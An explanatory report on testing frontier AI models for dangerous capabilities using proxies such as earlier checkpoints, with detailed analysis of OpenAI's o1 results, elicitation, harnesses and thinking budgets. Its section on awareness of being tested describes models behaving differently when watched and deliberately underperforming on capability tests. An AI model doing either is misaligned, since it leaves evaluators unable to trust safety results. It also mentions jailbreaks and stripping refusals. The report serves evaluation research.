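# Whether dangerous-capability tests must run on the final version of an AI model

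## Which versions of a model can be tested for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, before releasing them. Several developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The model keeps changing during testing because training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The final checkpoint is the one the developer releases, but the evaluators may have tested an earlier one.

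In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints and then kept improving the models before release (article by Cristina Criddle, reposted in Goldbach (2025), *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model other than the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. Neither the critic nor OpenAI quantified the difference.

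Later that month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a position between the two. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends testing a model identical or very similar to the deployed one. It adds that some developers were trying to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated metrics to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds, but that these techniques were "not yet reliable".

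### From base training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages, though in practice they overlap and repeat. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. They can filter out text that contains dangerous knowledge, so a decision made before any training can affect the results of later tests. In base training, the model then learns to predict text, which takes large amounts of computing power.

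Testers can learn only a little at this point. A base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) may be uninformative on an early-stage model. Testers can still measure perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts a given body of text. If perplexity on virology papers falls, for example, the model is probably learning virology, even if it can't yet reliably answer questions about it.

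Everything after base training is post-training. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI trained its o-series models this way, on the chains of reasoning they write before answering. Reinforcement learning yields many checkpoints, and developers test them during training. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the developer evaluates successive checkpoints for gains, regressions and unsafe behaviour, accepts one version, and uses it as the reference for the next round. The survey also cites evidence that reasoning scores vary with prompt format, text-generation settings and software configuration. Two checkpoints can therefore get different scores without differing in ability, which makes it harder to measure how much the model changed between them.

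Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model has learned to refuse, a low score on a dangerous task is ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have it and refuse to share it. Developers often interleave safety training with the rest of post-training, so there may be no distinct version from just before safety training to test.

Post-training ends with one or more release candidates, which are checkpoints the developer would be willing to ship if nothing goes wrong. Some developers test at this stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team behind the model of that name, an open model from Switzerland, tests every release candidate by hand in five languages and uses the results to help decide whether to release. The team also gives access to outside specialists, including the federal laboratory Spiez Lab for chemical, biological and nuclear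 risks and a commercial security firm for offensive cyber skills.

After release, a developer may still train the model further, connect it to new tools or change the filters around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* advises testing safeguards after fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) and again after each change of this kind. The developer's own staff may also use a model well before its public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. A developer that works this way needs test results at several dates, most of them before the final checkpoint exists.

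### What testers use in its place

Any model that testers use instead of the final checkpoint is a proxy model. There are four main kinds.

An earlier checkpoint is the same model with less training, though how much less varies widely. A checkpoint from the middle of base training may have most of its learning still to come, while a near-final checkpoint receives only further post-training, on the same base model, before release. The argument in the Financial Times was about near-final checkpoints, a term OpenAI had used itself, for instance in the notes on its o1 model that *Scope of testing* reproduces.

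A smaller model is trained in a similar way to the large one, but with less computing power or fewer parameters. It is useful because the developer can build it before committing to the large model. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The smaller runs were meant to inform a decision about a model that nobody had trained yet.

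A helpful-only model is a variant that the developer trains to answer every request. It can be as new and as large as the released model. Testers want it because refusals hide what a model can do, and a determined user may get around them with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or some cheap fine-tuning. *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls such variants "low-refusal models" and describes keeping them for testing as good practice. Where the developer has not trained one, testers can sometimes make their own. The Apertus team, for example, also runs its misuse tests on "abliterated" copies, from which it has stripped the refusals after training. If outside testers have access only to the safeguarded model, its score gives just a lower bound on what the model could do without its safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*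 (2025) points out.

The last kind of proxy is a predecessor, a model that the developer has already tested and usually released. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to the Financial Times article, it did so only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o, an earlier model, but none for newer ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that skipping such tests on new models could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks.

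One test can combine several of these substitutions. For example, a helpful-only variant of a checkpoint from a month before release differs from the shipped model in its refusals and in a month of training. A tester who wants to apply the result to the shipped model has to account for both differences.

### What the tests consist of, and how long they take

The cheapest tests are automated question sets. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge that may be relevant to misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while LAB-Bench covers practical biology research. Testers compare the model's percentage of correct answers with the scores of experts or earlier models. Agent tasks are more demanding. The model gets tools and has to finish a piece of work, such as fixing a fault in real software or solving a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a deliberately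 vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers measure the success rate over many attempts. This rate depends heavily on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, software and extra training to try to bring out the model's best performance.

In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and judge whether its help would get someone past a real obstacle. Trials with human participants come closest to the harm itself. One group works with the model, a control group works without it, and the difference between their results is the model's "uplift". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports two such results in biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. (Odds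 are successes divided by failures. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 percent in the other group.) The second study put 153 participants in a wet lab and found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage task. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol is very different from completing an experiment, but a developer who had run only the first study would have been more worried than one who had run only the second.

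The Frontier Model Forum gives rough durations, sorted by the purpose of the test:

| Assessment | What testers do | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks | Within days |
| Bottleneck | Check for specific skills that experts think stand between an attacker and severe harm | A few days to a couple of weeks near a threshold, longer if something turns up |
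| Threat simulation | Act out large parts of an attack, often with human participants | "Extremely resource intensive"; may not be feasible for every model |

The time allowed for testing has varied widely in practice. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedules to more efficient processes, including automation. The same article says that testing specially fine-tuned versions is expensive because it requires outside experts, purpose-built datasets, engineers' time and computing power, but it gives no figures.

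Developers test earlier checkpoints mainly because some tests are slow. Suppose a round of expert testing takes two weeks, and the developer wants to keep improving the model until launch. The developer must either delay the launch until two weeks after the last change or rely on results from a version at least two weeks old. If the tests reveal a problem and the developer retrains the model, the developer faces the same choice again. This is much less of a problem for a question set that runs overnight, since the developer can rerun it on the final checkpoint.

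The overnight tests are often enough for weak models, since a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to be much use to someone making a weapon. But question sets become less informative as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. When a model scores that close to experts, testers can no longer argue from the score that it knows too little to be dangerous. They then have to use red teaming, which is slower and more expensive. The pressure to test an old checkpoint is therefore greatest for the most capable models, where a mistake would do the most harm.

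Human trials almost always have to use proxy models. The 153-person laboratory study used models from mid-2025, which were about a year old when CSIS wrote about the study. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might run such trials periodically, independently of any particular release, and apply the findings to comparable models.

### Ruling in and ruling out

A test on a proxy can support the conclusion that a dangerous capability is present or that it is absent, but the second conclusion needs much more evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Safety Cases*, for tests of any model. A developer can show that a system has a capability by demonstrating it. A failed test is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because a better prompt might have brought it out, and a more advanced system might underperform on purpose. They recommend fine-tuning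 the model on the task and seeing whether it still fails, though they concede that nobody understands well when fine-tuning reliably brings out everything a model can do.

With a proxy there is a further unknown. Put the ability in question on a single scale, with the capability threshold at *T*. Let *S* be the score that testers got from the proxy, *e* the amount by which their elicitation fell short of the proxy's best, and *g* the gain in ability from the proxy to the final checkpoint. The final checkpoint's true ability is then *S* + *e* + *g*. Ruling out, which means concluding that the model is below the threshold, requires

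*S* + *e* + *g* < *T*

and the testers have measured only *S*. They need an upper limit on each of the other two terms. If the threshold is 60 and the checkpoint scores 45, there are 15 points to spare. Should better elicitation be worth up to 5 of them, the conclusion survives only if the remaining training adds less than 10. A safety margin is an allowance for those two terms. A tester who has no idea how large *g* might be cannot say how big the margin should be, and for that tester a score of 45 rules out nothing.

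Suppose instead that the checkpoint scores 65. The shortfall *e* cannot be negative, so better elicitation could only raise that score. The final checkpoint would have to lose more than 5 points of ability to fall below the threshold. That can happen, for example when a developer deliberately removes knowledge from a model, but developers mostly train models to improve them. A capability found in an earlier checkpoint is therefore strong evidence that the final one has it.

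Success by the other proxies needs careful interpretation. If a small model can do something dangerous, a larger one built on the same recipe very probably can too. A predecessor's success is much weaker evidence about a smaller, cheaper successor. If a helpful-only model succeeds, the released model most likely has the same knowledge, and whether users can get at it despite the model's refusals depends on the safeguards. If testers trained a variant further in the dangerous skill, its success shows what someone able to do the same training could achieve, which may be more than an ordinary user could.

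A developer who wrongly concludes that a model has a dangerous capability spends money on unnecessary safeguards or further tests, while one who misses a dangerous capability may release the model with too little protection. For this reason, developers may choose to send too many models for closer testing rather than too few, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 (the model whose testers were short of time) and the smaller o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any of the three categories that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a conclusion like this is based on tests of an earlier checkpoint, "basically identical" has to mean that training after the checkpoint added less ability than the checkpoint still needed to reach the threshold.

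## What changes between an earlier checkpoint and the released model?

Whether two checkpoints are "basically identical" depends on the kind of training done between them. Some training adds ability, some makes existing ability easier to measure, and safety training usually lowers scores on dangerous tasks. The developer can also let the model think for longer or connect it to better software without changing its weights. A test of any checkpoint, including the final one, can miss the effect of those changes.

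### More reinforcement learning

More reinforcement learning usually raises measured capability, because the training tasks often resemble the ones in the tests. Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed gains made after base training as a "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. This gain is the ratio *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the computing power used to train a model that reaches a certain score with a given technique, and *C′* is the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it.

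"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys published results on techniques applied after initial training and reports no new experiments. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The gain depended heavily on the test. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for teaching models to follow instructions, was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute on instruction following but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

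METR (2024), a research organisation that tests frontier models, gave several versions of GPT-4 the same simple agent software and 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small web service. The base model succeeded on about 5 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version on about 30 percent, a gain comparable to that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added new prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions. These changes raised the score to 38 percent, but this further improvement was not statistically significant.

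METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so weak elicitation may account for part of the first gap. METR tentatively concluded that a model that has already been trained competently for agent work is hard to improve dramatically. But METR was working from outside OpenAI, with prompts and the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI could do a lot more. Six months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its o-series reasoning models.

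In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how much more training compute would have been needed to match the gains from reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, used the curve to find the compute that would match o1's score, and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the result was about 9 times as much compute. Across all the models and tests Epoch examined, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. Epoch attributed roughly half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking it made possible. Epoch had to guess which models shared a base, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

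About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, probably because a program can check the answers, which provides a clear training signal. For the same reason, late reinforcement learning would probably improve hacking, where it is easy to check whether the model got into the system, more than the planning of biological experiments. An average over general benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular dangerous skill has improved.

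All these figures also cover whole stages of training, and a near-final checkpoint has already had most of that training. If reinforcement learning multiplies effective compute by 10 in total, and each tenth of the run multiplies it by the same amount, then the last tenth multiplies it by only about 1.26. But the gains may be less even than that. A developer who adds a new type of task late in the run could teach the model a skill that the earlier checkpoint barely had.

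### Instruction following, tools and long tasks

Training in instruction and format following also raises scores, partly because an automatic grader may reject a correct answer for its layout. When METR (2026) compared different kinds of agent software, its scoring code at first disqualified some correct answers that contained stray spaces or line breaks. In the sum *S* + *e* + *g*, part of this improvement is a fall in *e*, the shortfall in elicitation, because the earlier checkpoint already had the ability and the test failed to record it.

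OpenAI treated the changes between o1's near-final checkpoint and the released version as minor, giving better format and instruction following as its main examples, and concluded that the earlier test results still applied. On university-level hacking exercises, with 12 attempts at each, the near-final o1 solved 13 percent, while the older o1-preview solved 25 percent. OpenAI (2024) attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. If that is right, the released o1 might well have scored above 13 percent, because it followed instructions better than the checkpoint OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's conclusion was probably still safe, because it had also rated o1-preview's cyber risk as low, but the same change could matter for a model close to a threshold.

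Training a model to use tools also usually raises scores, by making up for the model's weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues analysed Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the original training compute. A checkpoint from just before this kind of training would look much weaker than the model that follows it, even though almost all of the training compute had already been used.

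Gains in reliability have their largest effect on long tasks. If a task has *n* independent steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the attempt, the chance of success is *p* to the power *n*. For a 20-step task, raising *p* from 80 to 90 percent raises the chance of success from about 1 percent to about 12 percent.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
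|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

The later checkpoint would score only 10 points higher than the earlier one on questions that test single steps, but it succeeds ten times as often on the full task. With 12 attempts, the earlier checkpoint has a 13 percent chance of at least one success and the later one has a 79 percent chance. The earlier checkpoint will therefore most likely score zero, as would a model with no relevant ability. Testers can partly avoid this problem by scoring the steps separately.

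The steps in a real task are rarely independent. A model that has misunderstood the task will fail several steps for the same reason, which makes the effect less steep. A model can also notice a mistake and try again. In the example, a model with 80 percent reliability that could detect every failure and retry once would complete each step 96 percent of the time, and the whole task 44 percent of the time. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore improve results more than getting more steps right at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning teaches this skill, among others. OpenAI says its o1 models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

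### Safety training and compression

Safety training lowers measured capability on tasks that look harmful. In one comparison with biology experts, OpenAI left out the overall results for its safety-trained models because those models consistently refused some of the questions. The effect can be negligible on tasks that look harmless. When OpenAI asked o1 to find the errors in laboratory protocols, the versions before and after safety training scored within about 2 points of each other.

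A newer form of safety training makes the loss harder to spot. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes training on "safe-completions", which teaches the model to help as far as the company's policy permits, for instance by explaining a sensitive subject in general terms without details that someone could act on. A grader looking for detail would give such an answer a low mark, even though it contains no refusal for a tester to count.

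Developers may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run. They can store its weights less precisely (quantization) or train a smaller model on its output (distillation). Both tend to lose some of the original's ability. The losses may be uneven, judging by the smaller models that OpenAI sells alongside its large ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent correctly without web access, the mini version 22 percent and the nano version 11 percent. Similarly, o1 scored 47 percent and o1-mini 7 percent, yet OpenAI describes o1-mini as particularly effective at coding. This evidence is indirect, because a smaller model is not the same as a compressed copy, but it suggests that compression could remove much of a model's knowledge of virology and leave most of its skill with software.

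Distillation produces a model that is less capable than the large model it learns from but more capable than the original small model. If the developer tested the small model before distillation, the released model is therefore more capable than the one tested. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations improved it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, for about 2.5 percent of the cost of training.

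### Longer thinking time

A user who pays for more computing power can let the same model think for longer, make more attempts or check more of its work. Testers limit this computing power, usually by capping the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the cap to between ten and a thousand times the usual one. They also let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room for more text, and submit an answer more than once. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics.

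The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how token budgets affect performance on hacking tasks. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's suite required budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

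AISI also found that newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did. If the same is true of later checkpoints, a budget that was ample for an early checkpoint may cut a later one off before it finishes, and the difference between their scores would then understate how much the model improved.

Giving a model more time does not always improve its results. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing power does little where a model can't check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues also cite studies in which longer runs made performance worse.

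Developers sometimes treat a model as unchanged for testing purposes when it is set to do more thinking. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power used in parallel, because it considered the existing results "strong proxies". McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in a persistent computer environment, so relying on existing results would be safer for a long hacking exercise than for a test of expert knowledge.

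### New agent software

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that passes a model's commands to its tools, returns the results, and controls what the model can remember and when it stops. A new harness can raise or lower a score with no change to the weights. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions.

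ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The first is the same for every developer's models and carries over only the model's own notes from one request to the next. The second uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap, since the second harness still gave 98.6 percent at maximum effort. At low effort, the score was 17.5 percent with the first harness and 98.0 percent with the second. More effort made a large difference with the first harness and almost none with the second, so a tester can't measure the effects of harness and effort separately and add them up.

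Most comparisons of harnesses find much smaller effects. METR expected critics to object that its simple, general-purpose harnesses understated the models' abilities, so it also tested Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses for their own models. Neither gave a significantly longer time horizon. Claude Code outperformed METR's harness in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

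*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment with three models, three harnesses and 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32 percent of the variance in success, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. The shares for model and harness look small because each result is a single pass or fail. If about half of all attempts succeeded, these shares would correspond to typical differences in success rate of about 8 percentage points between models and just under 3 between harnesses. The harness had more effect on token use. One of the models, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another.

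Larger gaps occur in ordinary software work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. Such gaps may depend partly on how well testers connect the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. In the paper's own experiments, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

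Competent harnesses seem to be largely interchangeable on average, and the big losses in performance come when a harness is badly connected or discards something the model relies on. The risk of discarding something important may grow as developers train models to work with their own software. METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, would use the Codex harness much better than GPT-5 did, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

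Using the same harness for both checkpoints helps make them comparable, but it is not quite enough. A harness that helps one model can hurt another, as *What Does a Harness Buy?* also found, so the best harness for the early checkpoint may not be the best for the final one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. The average could therefore stay steady even if the newly solved tasks were the few that had kept an attacker from causing serious harm.

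### Updates after release

A developer can change a model's weights again after release, which may raise or lower its test scores. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, and updated its weights that June. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too ready to flatter and agree with users. It also edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, though it notes that such edits affect a model's output less than post-training does. When OpenAI later compared GPT-5 with o3 and other deployed models, it warned that those models' scores might differ slightly from the ones it had published at their launch.

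A model can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. Small changes are also hard to detect. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, to be a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated the model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate to be 162 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes. An update that lengthened the horizon by a fifth would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty.

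### Awareness of being tested

Training can also change how much a test result can be trusted. A model may notice cues that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental OpenAI training run.

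In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for the same trend in open models with published checkpoints from several training stages. They gave each checkpoint of Olmo3-32B 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, took three responses to each, and had another model judge whether the responses showed any awareness of being tested. The share that did was 0.9 percent for the base model, 3.4 percent after training on example answers, 3.8 percent after training on preferences between answers, and 6.1 percent for the final reasoning version. Nearly all the signs in the final version were weak or ambiguous. In the smaller Olmo3-7B, the share rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent after the first stage of post-training and then fell slightly.

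What a model writes is an unreliable measure of whether it recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues could also tell test prompts from ordinary conversations from the models' internal activity, even in the base models, but that signal barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found stated awareness to be extremely rare in its tests and treats it as a lower bound on actual awareness. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

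Models do not always recognise that they are being tested. With the Codex harness, GPT-5 sometimes ended a fully automated test by offering further help to a user who did not exist, which METR took as a sign that it had not recognised its situation. But according to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

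These results concern honesty and conduct and do not show that models hide dangerous skills. The corresponding danger in a capability test is the deliberate underperformance that Clymer and colleagues warned about. If it became more common during training, *e* would grow from one checkpoint to the next, and the final checkpoint could score lower than an earlier one despite being more capable. A developer who repeated the tests just before release might take the lower score as good news, even though the earlier result was more accurate.

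## How much have checkpoints of the same model differed in tests?

Test results for two checkpoints of the same model are rarely public. When they are, the later checkpoint usually scores higher, typically by 3 to 14 percentage points on tests of hacking, programming and laboratory knowledge. One pair differs by 30 points, but the testers made too few attempts to show that the model had improved. The most detailed public results are for OpenAI's o1.

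### The near-final o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a safety report that mixed results from different versions of the model. OpenAI ran its tests of refusals, jailbreaks and factual accuracy on the released version. It used a near-final checkpoint for its Preparedness evaluations, which it uses to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Outside red teamers also worked with pre-release versions, some from as early as October.

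On several of the Preparedness tests, the near-final checkpoint did worse than o1-preview, the model it was meant to replace:

| Test | Near-final o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 13% | 25% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 40.9% | 41.3% |
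| MLE-bench (a bronze medal or better in machine-learning competitions, 10 attempts) | 24% | 37% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 33–34% | 36% |

The hacking scores come from just over a hundred "capture the flag" exercises. Each model had 12 attempts at each exercise and could use its tools up to 60 times per attempt. OpenAI does not say how many exercises were at each level, but if about 35 were collegiate, the 12-point gap amounts to roughly four exercises. The MLE-bench gap covers more tasks, about ten of 75 competitions.

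The near-final o1 often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its own code, but it sometimes carried out good ideas badly or stuck with an approach that wasn't working. OpenAI attributed most of the gap in hacking to weaker instruction following, which it improved before the release, but it kept the test scores from before that improvement.

The comparison was also uneven because the table sets a finished model against an unfinished one. OpenAI notes that the o1-preview results in the same report come from the version it had deployed. In its first report on o1-preview, in September 2024, OpenAI had used a near-final checkpoint for that model too. Comparing the two sets of o1-preview results could have been useful, at least on the persuasion tests, but OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model used in those tests at the same time, so a difference in scores could come from either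 change or both.

On 19 December, two weeks after the release, OpenAI added the list of checkpoints and the tests it had run on each. In the original report's chapter on safety challenges and evaluations, OpenAI had written only that the results applied to "the full family of o1 models" and that scores in production might vary slightly. The Preparedness chapter, further into the current report, describes the tested model as near-final, and OpenAI does not mark that sentence as a later addition. The list was already out of date by then, because OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and a footnote excludes that version from the report.

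### The dispute over the o1 results

Some readers took the table to mean that the released o1 was worse than o1-preview. The analyst Dylan Patel wrote that it was worse in many ways, and guessed that OpenAI had compressed it too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. He called the released o1 better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and said he was not sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

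In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this exchange and argues that it makes matters worse. OpenAI had published a report under o1's name to show that o1 was safe to release, but the report's capability results described a weaker model. He also complained that the report had no separate results for o1 pro, a more powerful version launched at the same time. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results applied to the released models, but two days later he had received no substantive answer.

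Mowshowitz also criticized the elicitation. He found the scores so low that he doubted they reflected what even the earlier checkpoint could do. OpenAI describes its Preparedness results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but Mowshowitz pointed out that a developer needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is safe.

Mowshowitz guessed wrong at least twice about which version the testers had used. He thought the refusal tests were from an earlier checkpoint, but OpenAI had run them on the released version. He also presumed that METR, whose results he found "rather scary", had tested the final o1, when it had tested an earlier checkpoint. With METR's basic harness, that checkpoint did worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the harness, among other changes by having the model choose from six options at each step, the checkpoint performed about as well as people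 who had two hours per task. METR still judged that around 70 percent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as errors in using the tools.

So the contrast that alarmed Mowshowitz supports his complaint about elicitation, since METR got a much stronger result from an early version of o1 by improving the software around it. The contrast cannot be evidence that the released o1 was much more capable than its checkpoints.

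Roon gave two reasons for using the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI was progressing so quickly that it had to write more of these reports, and the Preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, rather than to show off their full abilities. The first is a real constraint, but it doesn't explain why the results weren't clearly labeled. The second is an argument against testing a weaker checkpoint, because a score that is too low would merely undersell a model in advertising but could lead a company to certify a dangerous model as safe.

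OpenAI's conclusion about o1 was probably right where it mattered most. Even o1-preview's 25 percent on the collegiate exercises had earned only a low cyber rating. Two months later, the first model that OpenAI rated medium for cyber solved 55 percent of them without web access. The released o1 could have been much better than o1-preview and still fallen well short of that. OpenAI's policy at the time also allowed it to release models rated medium, so a medium cyber rating would not have stopped the launch. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. He was more worried that testing an old checkpoint with weak elicitation would one day cause OpenAI to miss a model that did deserve a high rating.

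### What later reports show about o1

Later reports only partly show how much the released o1 had gained. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) compares o1 with a newer model on hacking exercises, using o1's scores from the earlier reports. OpenAI warns that these scores may be too low, because it had since repaired faults in a few of the exercises and had not rerun them on the released o1.

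For programming, the difference can be inferred from the same report. OpenAI gives the newer model a score of 68 percent on SWE-bench Verified and calls this an uplift of 20 percent over o1. OpenAI means percentage points, since it also calls the difference between 68 and 72 percent on another test a 4 percent uplift. o1 therefore scored about 48 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the near-final checkpoint. The 48 percent figure must come from a new run, because no o1 or o1-preview variant in the December report scored above 41.3 percent.

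OpenAI described the test as a set of 500 tasks in December but used a fixed subset of 477 in the later report. If the near-final checkpoint had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the rest would be 0.409 × 500 / 477, or 42.9 percent, so the smaller set can explain at most 2 of the 7 points. OpenAI used the same harness, Agentless, for all its models up to then, and it averaged over five attempts per task, which would limit the effect of luck to about a point. A real improvement of around 5 points is the most likely explanation, although OpenAI doesn't identify the version of o1 it ran.

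OpenAI published another set of o1 scores in April 2025, as a comparison for its next models. OpenAI (2025) explains that the figures for models already on the market come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those at launch. Some of them varied by quite a lot:

| Test of o1 | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the system message over a conflicting user message | 78% | 85% |
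| Obeys the developer's message over a conflicting user message | 78% | 77% |
| Withholds a secret phrase when a developer's message tries to extract it | 70% | 89% |
| Refuses to give away an answer when the developer has set it up as a tutor | 92% | 99% |
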